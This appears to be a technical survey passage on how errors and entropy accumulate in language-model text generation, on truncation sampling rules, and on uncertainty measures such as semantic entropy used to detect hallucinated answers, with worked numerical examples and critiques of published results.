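Training yields θ = 1, the permitted value with the lowest loss. The rare prompt appears only once in 10,000 texts, but the model can lose probability on each of the 10,000 tokens that follow it, so the prompt's weight in the loss does not shrink as texts get longer. At θ = 1, the chance of writing all 10,000 ones is still practically zero (0.731¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), yet the frequency of one property of common texts has moved by 20 points.

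The squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0002 for the best model (θ = 0) and about 0.06 for the trained model (θ = 1), roughly 300 times as large. This ratio grows in proportion to H because the best model's error shrinks as 1/H while the trained model's error stays near 0.06.

Given the prompt, each token is independent of the others, so exposure bias has no effect. A flaw in training can affect a whole text even when no error causes another.

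### The square-root law

Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether an efficient method could make C grow more slowly than H. Jiang and colleagues give such a method for models with two possible tokens, d adjustable parameters and fixed features (a neural network learns its features). Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, returns a model from the class, and keeps C to the order of √H or d, whichever is smaller.

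It gives less weight to exceptional training texts, such as the row of ones. Ignoring them completely could leave the algorithm without a reliable direction for improving the model, so it adds back the ordinary training signal, multiplied by a small number τ. If a share α of the text is exceptional, the remaining error has one part of order α/τ and another of order τ · H · α. Setting τ = 1/√H makes both parts of order √H · α. For H = 10,000 tokens, that is 100α, compared with 10,000α for the full training signal (τ = 1).

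Jiang and colleagues also prove that no efficient method restricted to the class can improve on √H for every d. The result assumes NP ⊄ BPP, which is unproved and somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. This assumption means that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly, even using random choices. The proof turns a graph-labelling puzzle into a learning problem that has a good parameter setting if the puzzle has a solution. A learner with a smaller amplification factor could tell solvable puzzles from certain ones that are far from solvable, which is NP-hard.

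The next table shows how far off a property's frequency can be under each of the three growth rates. The calculations assume that the best model's Hellinger distance (the square root of the squared distance) is 0.01, which means that its frequency for any property is off by at most one percentage point. They also set the unspecified constants in the theorems to 1.

| Amplification factor C | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
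|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (ρ-estimator, unlimited computation) | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| √H (Jiang and colleagues' algorithm) | 3 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| H (log loss) | 10 points | 32 points | 100 points |

Efficient methods might still beat √H if they can return a model from outside the class. Jiang and colleagues' hard cases do not rule this out, because an unrestricted program solves them easily. It is also unknown whether an efficient method can achieve a factor below d when the model has fewer than √H parameters.

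### From distance to falsehood

These theorems describe the worst distribution that a method could face, and neither Rohatgi and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues estimate C for a real language model. A bound with a factor of C is also uninformative if the best model is already far from the truth. If that model's squared distance from the truth is 0.1, a C of 20 or more raises the bound to at least 2, the maximum squared distance, so the bound allows every possible outcome. √H reaches 20 at only 400 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for pretraining language models.

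The distances also measure agreement with the training text, including its falsehoods. If 10% of the answers in that text are false, a model that replaced exactly those answers with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but "I don't know" would be 10 percentage points more common in its answers than in the text. Developers deliberately move a model away from its pretraining text when they train it further to be accurate or to abstain, and a bound on its distance from that text then no longer limits its hallucination rate.

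Even where a bound applies, it covers the whole text and doesn't determine the hazard at each position. A 7-point difference in the share of texts with a false claim could arise entirely in the first sentence or build up gradually over 1,000 tokens.

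## Does a model become more uncertain as it writes?

Anyone with access to a model's next-token distributions can compute their entropy at every position without fact-checking the text. If mistakes build up as a model writes, entropy might rise too. It does rise when base models (those with only pretraining) sample from their full distributions, but it usually falls when they sample with commonly used truncation.

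### Entropy calibration

To tell whether entropy is too high, researchers need something to compare it with. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, chose the model's log loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

H(q) = L(p, q)

Here q is the model's distribution over whole texts and p is the distribution of human text, so a calibrated model assigns its own samples the same log probability, on average, as text that people wrote. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe text with too much entropy as incoherent and text with too little as repetitive.

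In the earlier example, "The dog chased", the model had an entropy of 1.22 bits and a log loss of 1.45 bits, so it was overconfident. Raising the temperature to about 1.5 brings both to 1.41 bits, which is also the lowest log loss that any temperature gives. This is because, for a single prediction, the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to the slope of the log loss with respect to temperature. That slope is zero where the log loss is lowest, so the two are equal there.

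The two quantities also depend on different contexts. At token 500, log loss is measured after 499 human-written tokens, while entropy is measured after 499 tokens from the model. A model that is calibrated at the first token can therefore be far from calibrated at token 500.

### How far entropy can drift

Suppose a model's KL divergence from human text averages ε nats per token. In Cao and colleagues' summary of the earlier paper, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as

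ε + √(ε · t)

With ε = 0.00001, this is 0.003 nats at the first token, 0.1 at token 1,000 and 0.32 at token 10,000.

The summary leaves out some large factors. For a vocabulary of M tokens and a text of T tokens, Braverman and colleagues prove that the average gap per token is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

The theorem first mixes a tiny share of random text into the model so that no probability is zero. With the same ε, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is 1.5 nats. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 15 nats, which is uninformative because a distribution over 50,000 tokens can have at most 10.8 nats of entropy.

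The gap can grow because the divergence adds up along the text. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total divergence is ε · t, a share of the model's texts of order √(ε · t) can be unlike anything people write. The next-token distributions in those texts may be close to uniform, which would raise the average entropy. The log loss stays the same because human text contains none of these contexts.

For example, suppose each token has a 0.001% chance (ε = 0.00001) of being one that no person would write there, and every token after such a token has 5 extra nats of entropy. By token 1,000, about 1% of texts contain such a token, and the average entropy has risen by 0.05 nats.

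Braverman and colleagues found much larger gaps in real models. They report the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this number was 23.7 on human web text and 61.2 on its own output, an entropy gap of 0.95 nats. The number also rose in the three other models they tested, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7.

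### Nineteen base models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the drift persists in larger and newer models. They used 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages (WikiText), stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests), with 5,000 examples in each setting. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of human text and ran to at most 1,024 tokens.

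On human text, the log loss stayed flat or fell slightly with position. On the models' own text, entropy rose with position, moving further above the log loss. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for Wikipedia passages and stories, but more slowly in larger models for code.

In excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B, the text with the highest entropy is gibberish, and the text with the lowest is repetitive or copies the training data. Cao and colleagues rate the excerpts in between as high quality, but these can still contain errors. In one of them, a game show debuts on August 13 and has a showcase "the following evening on August 19". A low-entropy excerpt, at 0.82 nats, contains the phrase "Following the outbreak of World War II in 1941", which is two years late.

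### Rare tokens as a possible cause

To explain the drift, Cao and colleagues analyse a much simpler model. Its training text consists of m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/iᵅ. A smaller α gives a heavier tail, so rare tokens make up more of the text. The model stores how often each token occurred and writes by drawing tokens in proportion to these counts. If it draws a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and every later token has C extra nats of entropy.

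The chance q of derailing at each step is the number of tokens that occurred exactly once, K, divided by m. If a ten-token training text contains "the" four times, "dog" three times, "sat" twice and "axolotl" once, q is 10%. (Kalai and colleagues' bound on wrong birthdays uses the same kind of share, the facts that appear once.)

How q changes with more data follows in three steps:

1. A token with probability pᵢ occurs exactly once with probability m · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ⁻¹. Adding this up over all tokens gives the expected value of K.
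2. A token that should occur many times almost never occurs just once, and a token with a tiny pᵢ usually doesn't occur at all. Most of K therefore comes from tokens for which m · pᵢ is close to 1.
3. Since pᵢ is proportional to 1/iᵅ, those tokens have ranks of order m^(1/α), and there are about that many of them. K therefore grows as m^(1/α).

Dividing by m gives

q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

Cao and colleagues derive this formula, including the constant, for an infinite vocabulary and a large m. With α = 1.5, a thousand times as much data divides q by 10. With α = 1.114, it only halves q, because the extra data keeps adding new tokens that occur only once.

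After t steps, a share 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ of texts has derailed. This is close to q · t while that product is small, so the entropy at step t is about

Hₜ ≈ H₀ + q · t · C

Entropy thus rises linearly at first and levels off once nearly every text has derailed. While the rise is linear, the total excess entropy over a text grows with the square of its length, the same rate at which Ross and Bagnell's theorem allows mistakes to accumulate.

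### Would more data stop the drift?

If the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to q, it should shrink as a power of the amount of data, with exponent 1/α − 1. Cao and colleagues measured α from word frequencies in each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with those they fitted to the models.

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Pythia and Llama 2 | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted data increase for a tenfold smaller gap |
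|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 | no valid prediction |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 | 10¹⁰ times |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | 10³ times |

The last column follows from the exponent. If the gap shrinks as m^(−0.10), making it ten times smaller requires multiplying m by 10¹⁰, because (10¹⁰)^0.10 = 10. A training set of ten trillion tokens would have to grow to 10²³ tokens. Even the newer families' fitted exponent of −0.13 implies about 50 million times as much data.

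The theory correctly predicts that the gap shrinks faster for code than for prose, but the numerical agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the WikiText figure falls outside the formula's valid range, which requires α above 1. Below that, the terms 1/iᵅ add up to infinity, so they cannot be turned into probabilities, and a positive exponent would eventually push q above 100%.

The fits also relate the gap to model size, while the formula uses the amount of data. To connect the two, Cao and colleagues assume that model size and data grow in proportion, but Pythia's developers trained every model size on the same data. Older and newer families also differ by about 0.15 on the same dataset, which α cannot explain. Cao and colleagues suspect changes in the training data and call for tests on more datasets. Their curves are averages, so they cannot show whether entropy rises specifically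 after rare tokens.

### When uncertainty falls instead

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found the opposite trend. They measured the effective number of choices per token, again the exponential of the entropy. In most of their tasks it fell as the text grew, both in base models and in models with further training. They removed the least likely tokens before sampling, whereas Cao and colleagues kept them. This could explain the different results if unlikely tokens cause uncertainty to rise, but the tasks and prompts also differed.

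In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens. The number of choices jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Models can therefore become more certain again after a nonsensical context, at least with truncation, whereas the rare-token model is based on the assumption that a derailed text never recovers.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, also lowers entropy. Yang and colleagues found that tuned models had two to five times fewer effective choices overall, and sometimes ten times fewer at the start of an answer (1.2 instead of 12). In Cao and colleagues' experiments, tuning reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The exception was Llama 3, where tuning seemed to widen the gap between entropy and log loss, but the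 researchers suspect a fault in their tokenizer settings. Chatbots can therefore write long, coherent answers even if base models drift, because tuning lowers entropy, though it also makes the model fit human text less well.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can produce other patterns. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that entropy was highest at the start and end of responses, and that late tokens had higher entropy in wrong answers than in right ones. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that was strongly rewarded for entropy during training and ended up writing mostly meaningless text, with high entropy at nearly every token. The paper suggests that early spikes in entropy set off later ones, which is plausible, but it doesn't test this.

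### Top-k, top-p and min-p sampling

Truncation removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 100%. The three common rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

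*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives a model's probabilities for the word after "The battle that ensued". The table applies each rule to these probabilities.

| Next word | Full distribution | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3% | 81.7% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| lasted | 9.5% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
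| between | 6.2% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 0 |
| left | 4.5% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| would | 3.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seemed | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 5.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p needs four words to pass 90%. Min-p cuts at a tenth of 70.3%, or 7.03%, which leaves two.

The rules also differ when the model is confident. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model is completing a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and it gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Top-p and min-p at the settings above keep only "light", while top-k also keeps "sunlight" and "water". At a temperature of 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and "water" rises to 3.4%. Top-p then keeps "water", but min-p still removes it because its probability is just below the cutoff of 3.44%.

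All three rules can remove words that people use. "The battle that ensued would" is a good beginning, but each rule in the table gives "would" a probability of zero, so its surprise is infinite. Strictly speaking, this makes the log loss on human text infinite too. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss, because a model keeps it low only by giving some probability to everything people write.

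They measured the trade-off with temperature, which never reduces a probability to zero. Suppose people continue a sentence with one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the model assigns the same probabilities. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.47 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 98.8% and 1.2%. Entropy drops to 0.10 bits, but log loss rises to 0.65 bits, and the second word appears once in 82 samples instead of once in ten.

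In the real models, lowering the temperature from 1 towards 0.8 had the same two effects. Extra entropy builds up on the model's own text, but a lower temperature also sharpens predictions on human-written text where they already fitted well. The temperature that closed the gap was similar for small and large models, which may explain why people truncate the distributions of both by similar amounts.

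Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves both quality and diversity. At a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of a set of school maths problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p, so min-p's large advantage appears only at the higher temperature, where both rules do worse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and found that the original analysis of human ratings had left out a third of the scores. When they included those scores and corrected for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons. They also ran nine model types on the maths problems, giving each rule the same amount of tuning, and min-p did about as well as the others. These results give little reason to think that min-p escapes the trade-off.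 Some other truncation rules aim for factual accuracy instead of fluency.

### Calibration without the trade-off

In principle, a model can lose its extra entropy without fitting human text any worse. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every whole text to the power 1 + α (α is an adjustable setting here, not the power-law exponent), rescale the results to sum to 1, and choose the α with the lowest log loss. As with "The dog chased", entropy then equals log loss. The log loss cannot get worse, because α = 0 gives back the original model. But rescaling requires summing over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens.

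Cao and colleagues approximate this method one token at a time:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α) · e^(−α · F)

F is the token's future entropy, the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model picks that token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but one leads to 200 nats of future entropy and the other to 230. With α = 0.05, their probabilities become 82% and 18%. Lowering the ordinary temperature would leave both at 50%, because its effect doesn't depend on future entropy.

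Their theorem assumes that a learning algorithm can predict future entropy with an average error of at most δ. The gap between entropy and log loss is then at most about 2δ per token, plus a small term for imperfect tuning of α, and the log loss is no higher than before. Guaranteeing a gap of about 0.1 nats would require predicting future entropy to within 0.05 nats on average, even when it totals hundreds of nats. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for each position and candidate token, which means 50 million predictors for the text above. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable in theory.

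In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) built a practical version that looks only four tokens ahead. Its entropy followed the log loss more closely than that of top-k, top-p or min-p. A language model acting as judge preferred its stories to those from min-p 58% of the time. On school maths problems it scored 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding. All the maths scores are multiples of 1/82, so the test probably had 82 problems and the lead was only five problems. Its summaries were also more similar to the source article than those from top-p (0.19 against 0.18). Ahmed and Singh therefore describe them as more faithful, but a summary can be similar to its source and still get a fact wrong.

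### Why random sampling has no drift

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* that a model's "cumulative prediction error" has no drift. Their "error" is the difference between the token that the model samples and the probabilities from which it samples. It does not measure mistakes, so the result does not contradict the rise in entropy.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. If it samples A, the result is (1, 0) and the error is (1, 0) − (0.9, 0.1) = (0.1, −0.1). If it samples B, the error is (−0.9, 0.9). The average error is zero for both tokens. For A, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.

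The same holds at every step, whatever the earlier text, so the running total of errors also averages zero. A process like this is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. The result depends on sampling from the stated probabilities. Greedy decoding would pick A every time, and after 100 such steps the total would be (10, −10).

The total still fluctuates, and its variance is the sum of the contributions from each step. In the example, the squared length of the error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for A and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for B. The average is

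0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

A hundred such steps give a variance of 18. In general, each step adds 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, here 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. Zhu and colleagues show that one can estimate the total variance using only the probability p that the model gave each sampled token, by adding up 1 − p. In the example, 1 − p also averages 0.18 per step (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9).

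Measurements on eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, matched the formula to within 3%. Since the formula holds for any model that samples from its own probabilities, the match mainly confirms that the software samples correctly. The variance divided by the length of the text had a correlation of 0.99 with entropy, so it adds almost nothing new as an average measure of uncertainty. If a model's entropy rises as it writes, the variance added per step will usually rise too, while the average error stays at zero.

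None of these quantities depends on which token is true. The step adds 0.18 whether A or B makes the sentence true. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1 as Ada Lovelace's birthplace is wrong every time, but its entropy, sampling error and variance at that token are all zero.

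## How is uncertainty about an answer measured, and does it detect falsehoods?

The spread of a next-token distribution could be a useful warning sign if it tends to be wider when the answer is false, even though the distribution doesn't mark answers as true or false. Researchers test this by computing an uncertainty score for each of many answers, checking the answers, and seeing whether the false ones score higher. The result depends on the score, the questions, and how the answers are checked.

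### Missing knowledge and several good answers

A model's answers to a question can vary because it lacks the relevant knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has several good answers (aleatoric uncertainty). Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) contrast two medical questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The first is which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes. The answer is insulin, so varied answers are a sign that the model doesn't know. The second is which drug to use for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and several other drugs are reasonable answers, so even a well-informed model's answers should vary.

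Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. Tomov and colleagues split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*, p)

This is the earlier split of log loss, applied to the meanings of whole answers. One test question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. In Wikipedia, 188 mentions support "Elsa" and 91 support "Anna", so p* is 67% for "Elsa" and 33% for "Anna", and the aleatoric part is 0.63 nats. A model with the same probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 nats and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that answers "Elsa" 95% of the time has a lower entropy, 0.20 nats, but an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.4 nats.

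Epistemic uncertainty in this sense measures how well a model fits the distribution of answers, rather than whether its answers are true. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is infinite because it assigns zero probability to "Anna".

No formula can recover the two parts from p alone. If a model assigns a 50% probability to each of two answers, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when both are equally good and 0.69 nats when only one is correct. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any number of answers.

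The problem disappears if every question has exactly one correct answer. The aleatoric part is then zero, and the epistemic part is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. High entropy therefore guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. With two possible answers, for example, an entropy of 0.56 nats or more means neither has a probability above 75%, so the epistemic part is at least 0.29 nats.

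Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average. Suppose a model's surprise at the correct answer (its negative log probability) averages 0.2 nats, and on half of all questions the entropy is low enough that one answer has a probability of at least 99%. When that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 1%, so the surprise is at least 4.6 nats. Confident wrong answers can then occur on at most 0.2/4.6 = 4.3% of all questions, or 8.7% of the confident half. Because this guarantee depends on the model's average accuracy, it offers little assurance on a topic where the model is often confidently wrong.

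### Token entropy and sequence probability

The cheapest measures need only one answer. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the answer's positions. Sequence probability uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. By the chain rule, the log probability of an answer s to a question x is

ln P(s | x) = Σᵢ ln P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

A low value marks the answer as suspect. But each extra token can only lower the sum, so long answers tend to look suspect whatever they claim. Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens N:

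(1/N) · Σᵢ ln P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

Perplexity, another common score, is e raised to minus this average.

Normalising log probability by length can change which of two answers looks more suspect. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at each token has a total log probability of −1.05, so it looks more suspect than the one-token answer until the total is divided by its ten tokens, which gives −0.11.

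Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens can also hide a doubtful fact. If nine tokens of an answer are certain and the tenth, a birthplace, has a probability of 0.1, the average is −0.23. A correct answer that could have been phrased in many ways might have a probability of 0.75 at each of its ten tokens. Its average is −0.29, which looks worse. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that normalising by length amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, and has little theoretical justification. In their tests, normalising made a large difference on one dataset and none on the other.

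### Ensembles and dropout

The classical way to isolate missing knowledge is to compare several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They should agree where the data settle the answer and differ where they don't. If p̄ is the average of the models' distributions, the disagreement between them is the mutual information:

MI = H(p̄) − (average entropy of the individual models)

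Suppose one model is certain that Ada Lovelace was born in London and another is certain that she was born in Paris. The average of their predictions gives each city 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information (MI) is 0.69 - 0 = 0.69 nats. If both models instead give each city 50%, the entropy of the average and each model's own entropy are both 0.69 nats, so MI is zero.

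Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units on each pass, so repeated passes give slightly different distributions, which go into the same formula.

Neither approach suits the largest models well. Kuhn and colleagues decided against ensembles because training several large models is expensive, and they considered leading models too big for efficient approximations. Dropout also requires access to the network itself, which users of closed models lack. Combining existing models from different developers costs less. Tomov and colleagues combined Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. On trivia questions with one correct answer, the mutual information correctly ranked pairs of questions by epistemic uncertainty 85% to 87% of the time.

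With only one model, MI is zero by definition, so all the entropy is in the second term, which the classical theory treats as aleatoric. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. By that convention, the uncertainty in DeepSeek-V3's three different guesses at Kalai's birthday is aleatoric, even though the date is fixed and the model doesn't know it. *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models* argues that two categories are too few, because the wording of the prompt and the surrounding context also change a model's predictions.

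### Semantic entropy

Entropy over exact wordings treats every paraphrase as a separate answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats, even though one meaning has 90% of the probability. Semantic entropy merges the paraphrases first:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling.
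2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The probabilities within each cluster c are added up, and the entropy is taken over clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

For the French capital, merging leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats.

If the token probabilities are unavailable, as they often are for closed models, the share of samples in each cluster can stand in for P(c | x). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that this discrete version works about as well. Suppose that seven of ten samples place Ada Lovelace's birth in London, two in Paris and one in Rome. Then

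SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The minimum is 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, and the maximum is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, when all ten differ in meaning. The formula printed in the 2023 paper averages −ln P(c | x) over the clusters with equal weight. It would give 1.42 nats here, because the single "Rome" counts as much as the seven "London" answers. The 2024 version weights each cluster by its probability.

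Ten samples can miss uncertainty. If a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, all ten samples agree in 35% of cases, and the discrete estimate of entropy is then zero, although the true value is at least 0.33.

The clustering can also go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their clustering model judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

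### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the yes-or-no test of equivalence with degrees of similarity. They arrange the similarities between n answers in a matrix, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and compute its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These are never negative and also add up to 1, so they have an entropy, known as the von Neumann entropy:

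VNE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Take two answers with a similarity of 0.5. The similarity matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Dividing by 2 gives

[ 0.50 0.25 ]
[ 0.25 0.50 ]

The eigenvalues of this matrix are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity. Here s = 0.5, so the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56 nats. At s = 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, the semantic entropy of two separate clusters. At s = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the entropy is zero, as for two paraphrases in one cluster.

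Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering of the answers, there is a matrix whose eigenvalues have an entropy equal to the semantic entropy. For the clusters of seven, two and one, it is a ten-by-ten matrix with 0.1 wherever two answers share a cluster and 0 elsewhere. Each cluster forms a block with a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the cluster's share of the answers. The non-zero eigenvalues are therefore 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their entropy is again 0.80.

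In practice the similarities come from a language model that labels each pair of answers in both directions. An implication counts as 1 point, a neutral label as 0.5 and a contradiction as 0. The best version of the method uses these points as link strengths in a network and calculates how much heat would flow between answers in a time t. For two answers with a total of w points, their similarity is tanh(t · w). With t = 0.55, two neutral labels (w = 1) give the 0.5 in the example, but perfect paraphrases (w = 2) reach only 0.8, which leaves 0.33 nats of entropy. A larger t reduces this remainder but also raises the similarity of answers that are merely compatible.

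### The original results

The usual measure of how well these scores detect false answers is AUROC, the probability that a random false answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random true one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false answers have semantic entropies of 0.8 and 0.3, and three true ones have 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random score gets 0.5 on average.

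AUROC doesn't measure what share of the flagged answers are false. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of false answers and 20% of true ones. If half of all answers are false, 75% of the flagged answers are false. If only 5% of all answers are false, that share drops to 14%, even though the AUROC is the same.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia, with no supporting text) and CoQA (questions about a given passage). For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the different meanings among ten samples had 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the samples had 1.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was correct and 3.9 when it was wrong.

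Farquhar and colleagues extended this work to chat models and full-sentence answers. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, using 400 test questions from each. They withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over wordings. The AUROC was 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The paper also adapts semantic entropy to single claims within biographies.

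Kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy in most of 60 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. But with Falcon 40B on Google search questions, kernel language entropy did worse, with 0.76 compared with 0.78.

### How the correctness metric changes the ranking

To compute an AUROC, researchers must first decide which answers are false. Kuhn and colleagues, like many others, used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If P is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and R the share of the reference's words, then

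ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer counts as correct if its F1 score against the reference answer exceeds 0.3. Suppose the reference is "London" and the model writes "Ada Lovelace was born in London". One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.29. The correct answer therefore counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of more than five words fails. If the reference is instead "Ada Lovelace was born in London", the false answer "Ada Lovelace was born in Paris" scores 0.83 and counts as correct.

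*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined how much this matters, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and more than 11,000 questions from three datasets (NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA). For each question, the study drew ten samples to measure uncertainty and one low-temperature answer to check. It labelled that answer separately with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini as a judge.

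Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers, which were chosen to include many that ROUGE and the judge labeled differently. Both methods detected 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong. But the people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. These percentages would be different for a random selection of answers.

The table shows the AUROC of six detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's internal activations are.

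| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 (1st) | 0.678 (2nd) |
| EigenScore | 0.873 (2nd) | 0.669 (3rd) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (3rd) | 0.584 (5th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (4th) | 0.729 (1st) |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 (5th) | 0.645 (4th) |
| LogDet | 0.628 (6th) | 0.508 (6th) |

Semantic entropy rises from fourth place to first because the scores of the three detectors ahead of it fall more. Perplexity's score drops 31% from its original 0.852. The paper's headline figure for this drop is 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score.

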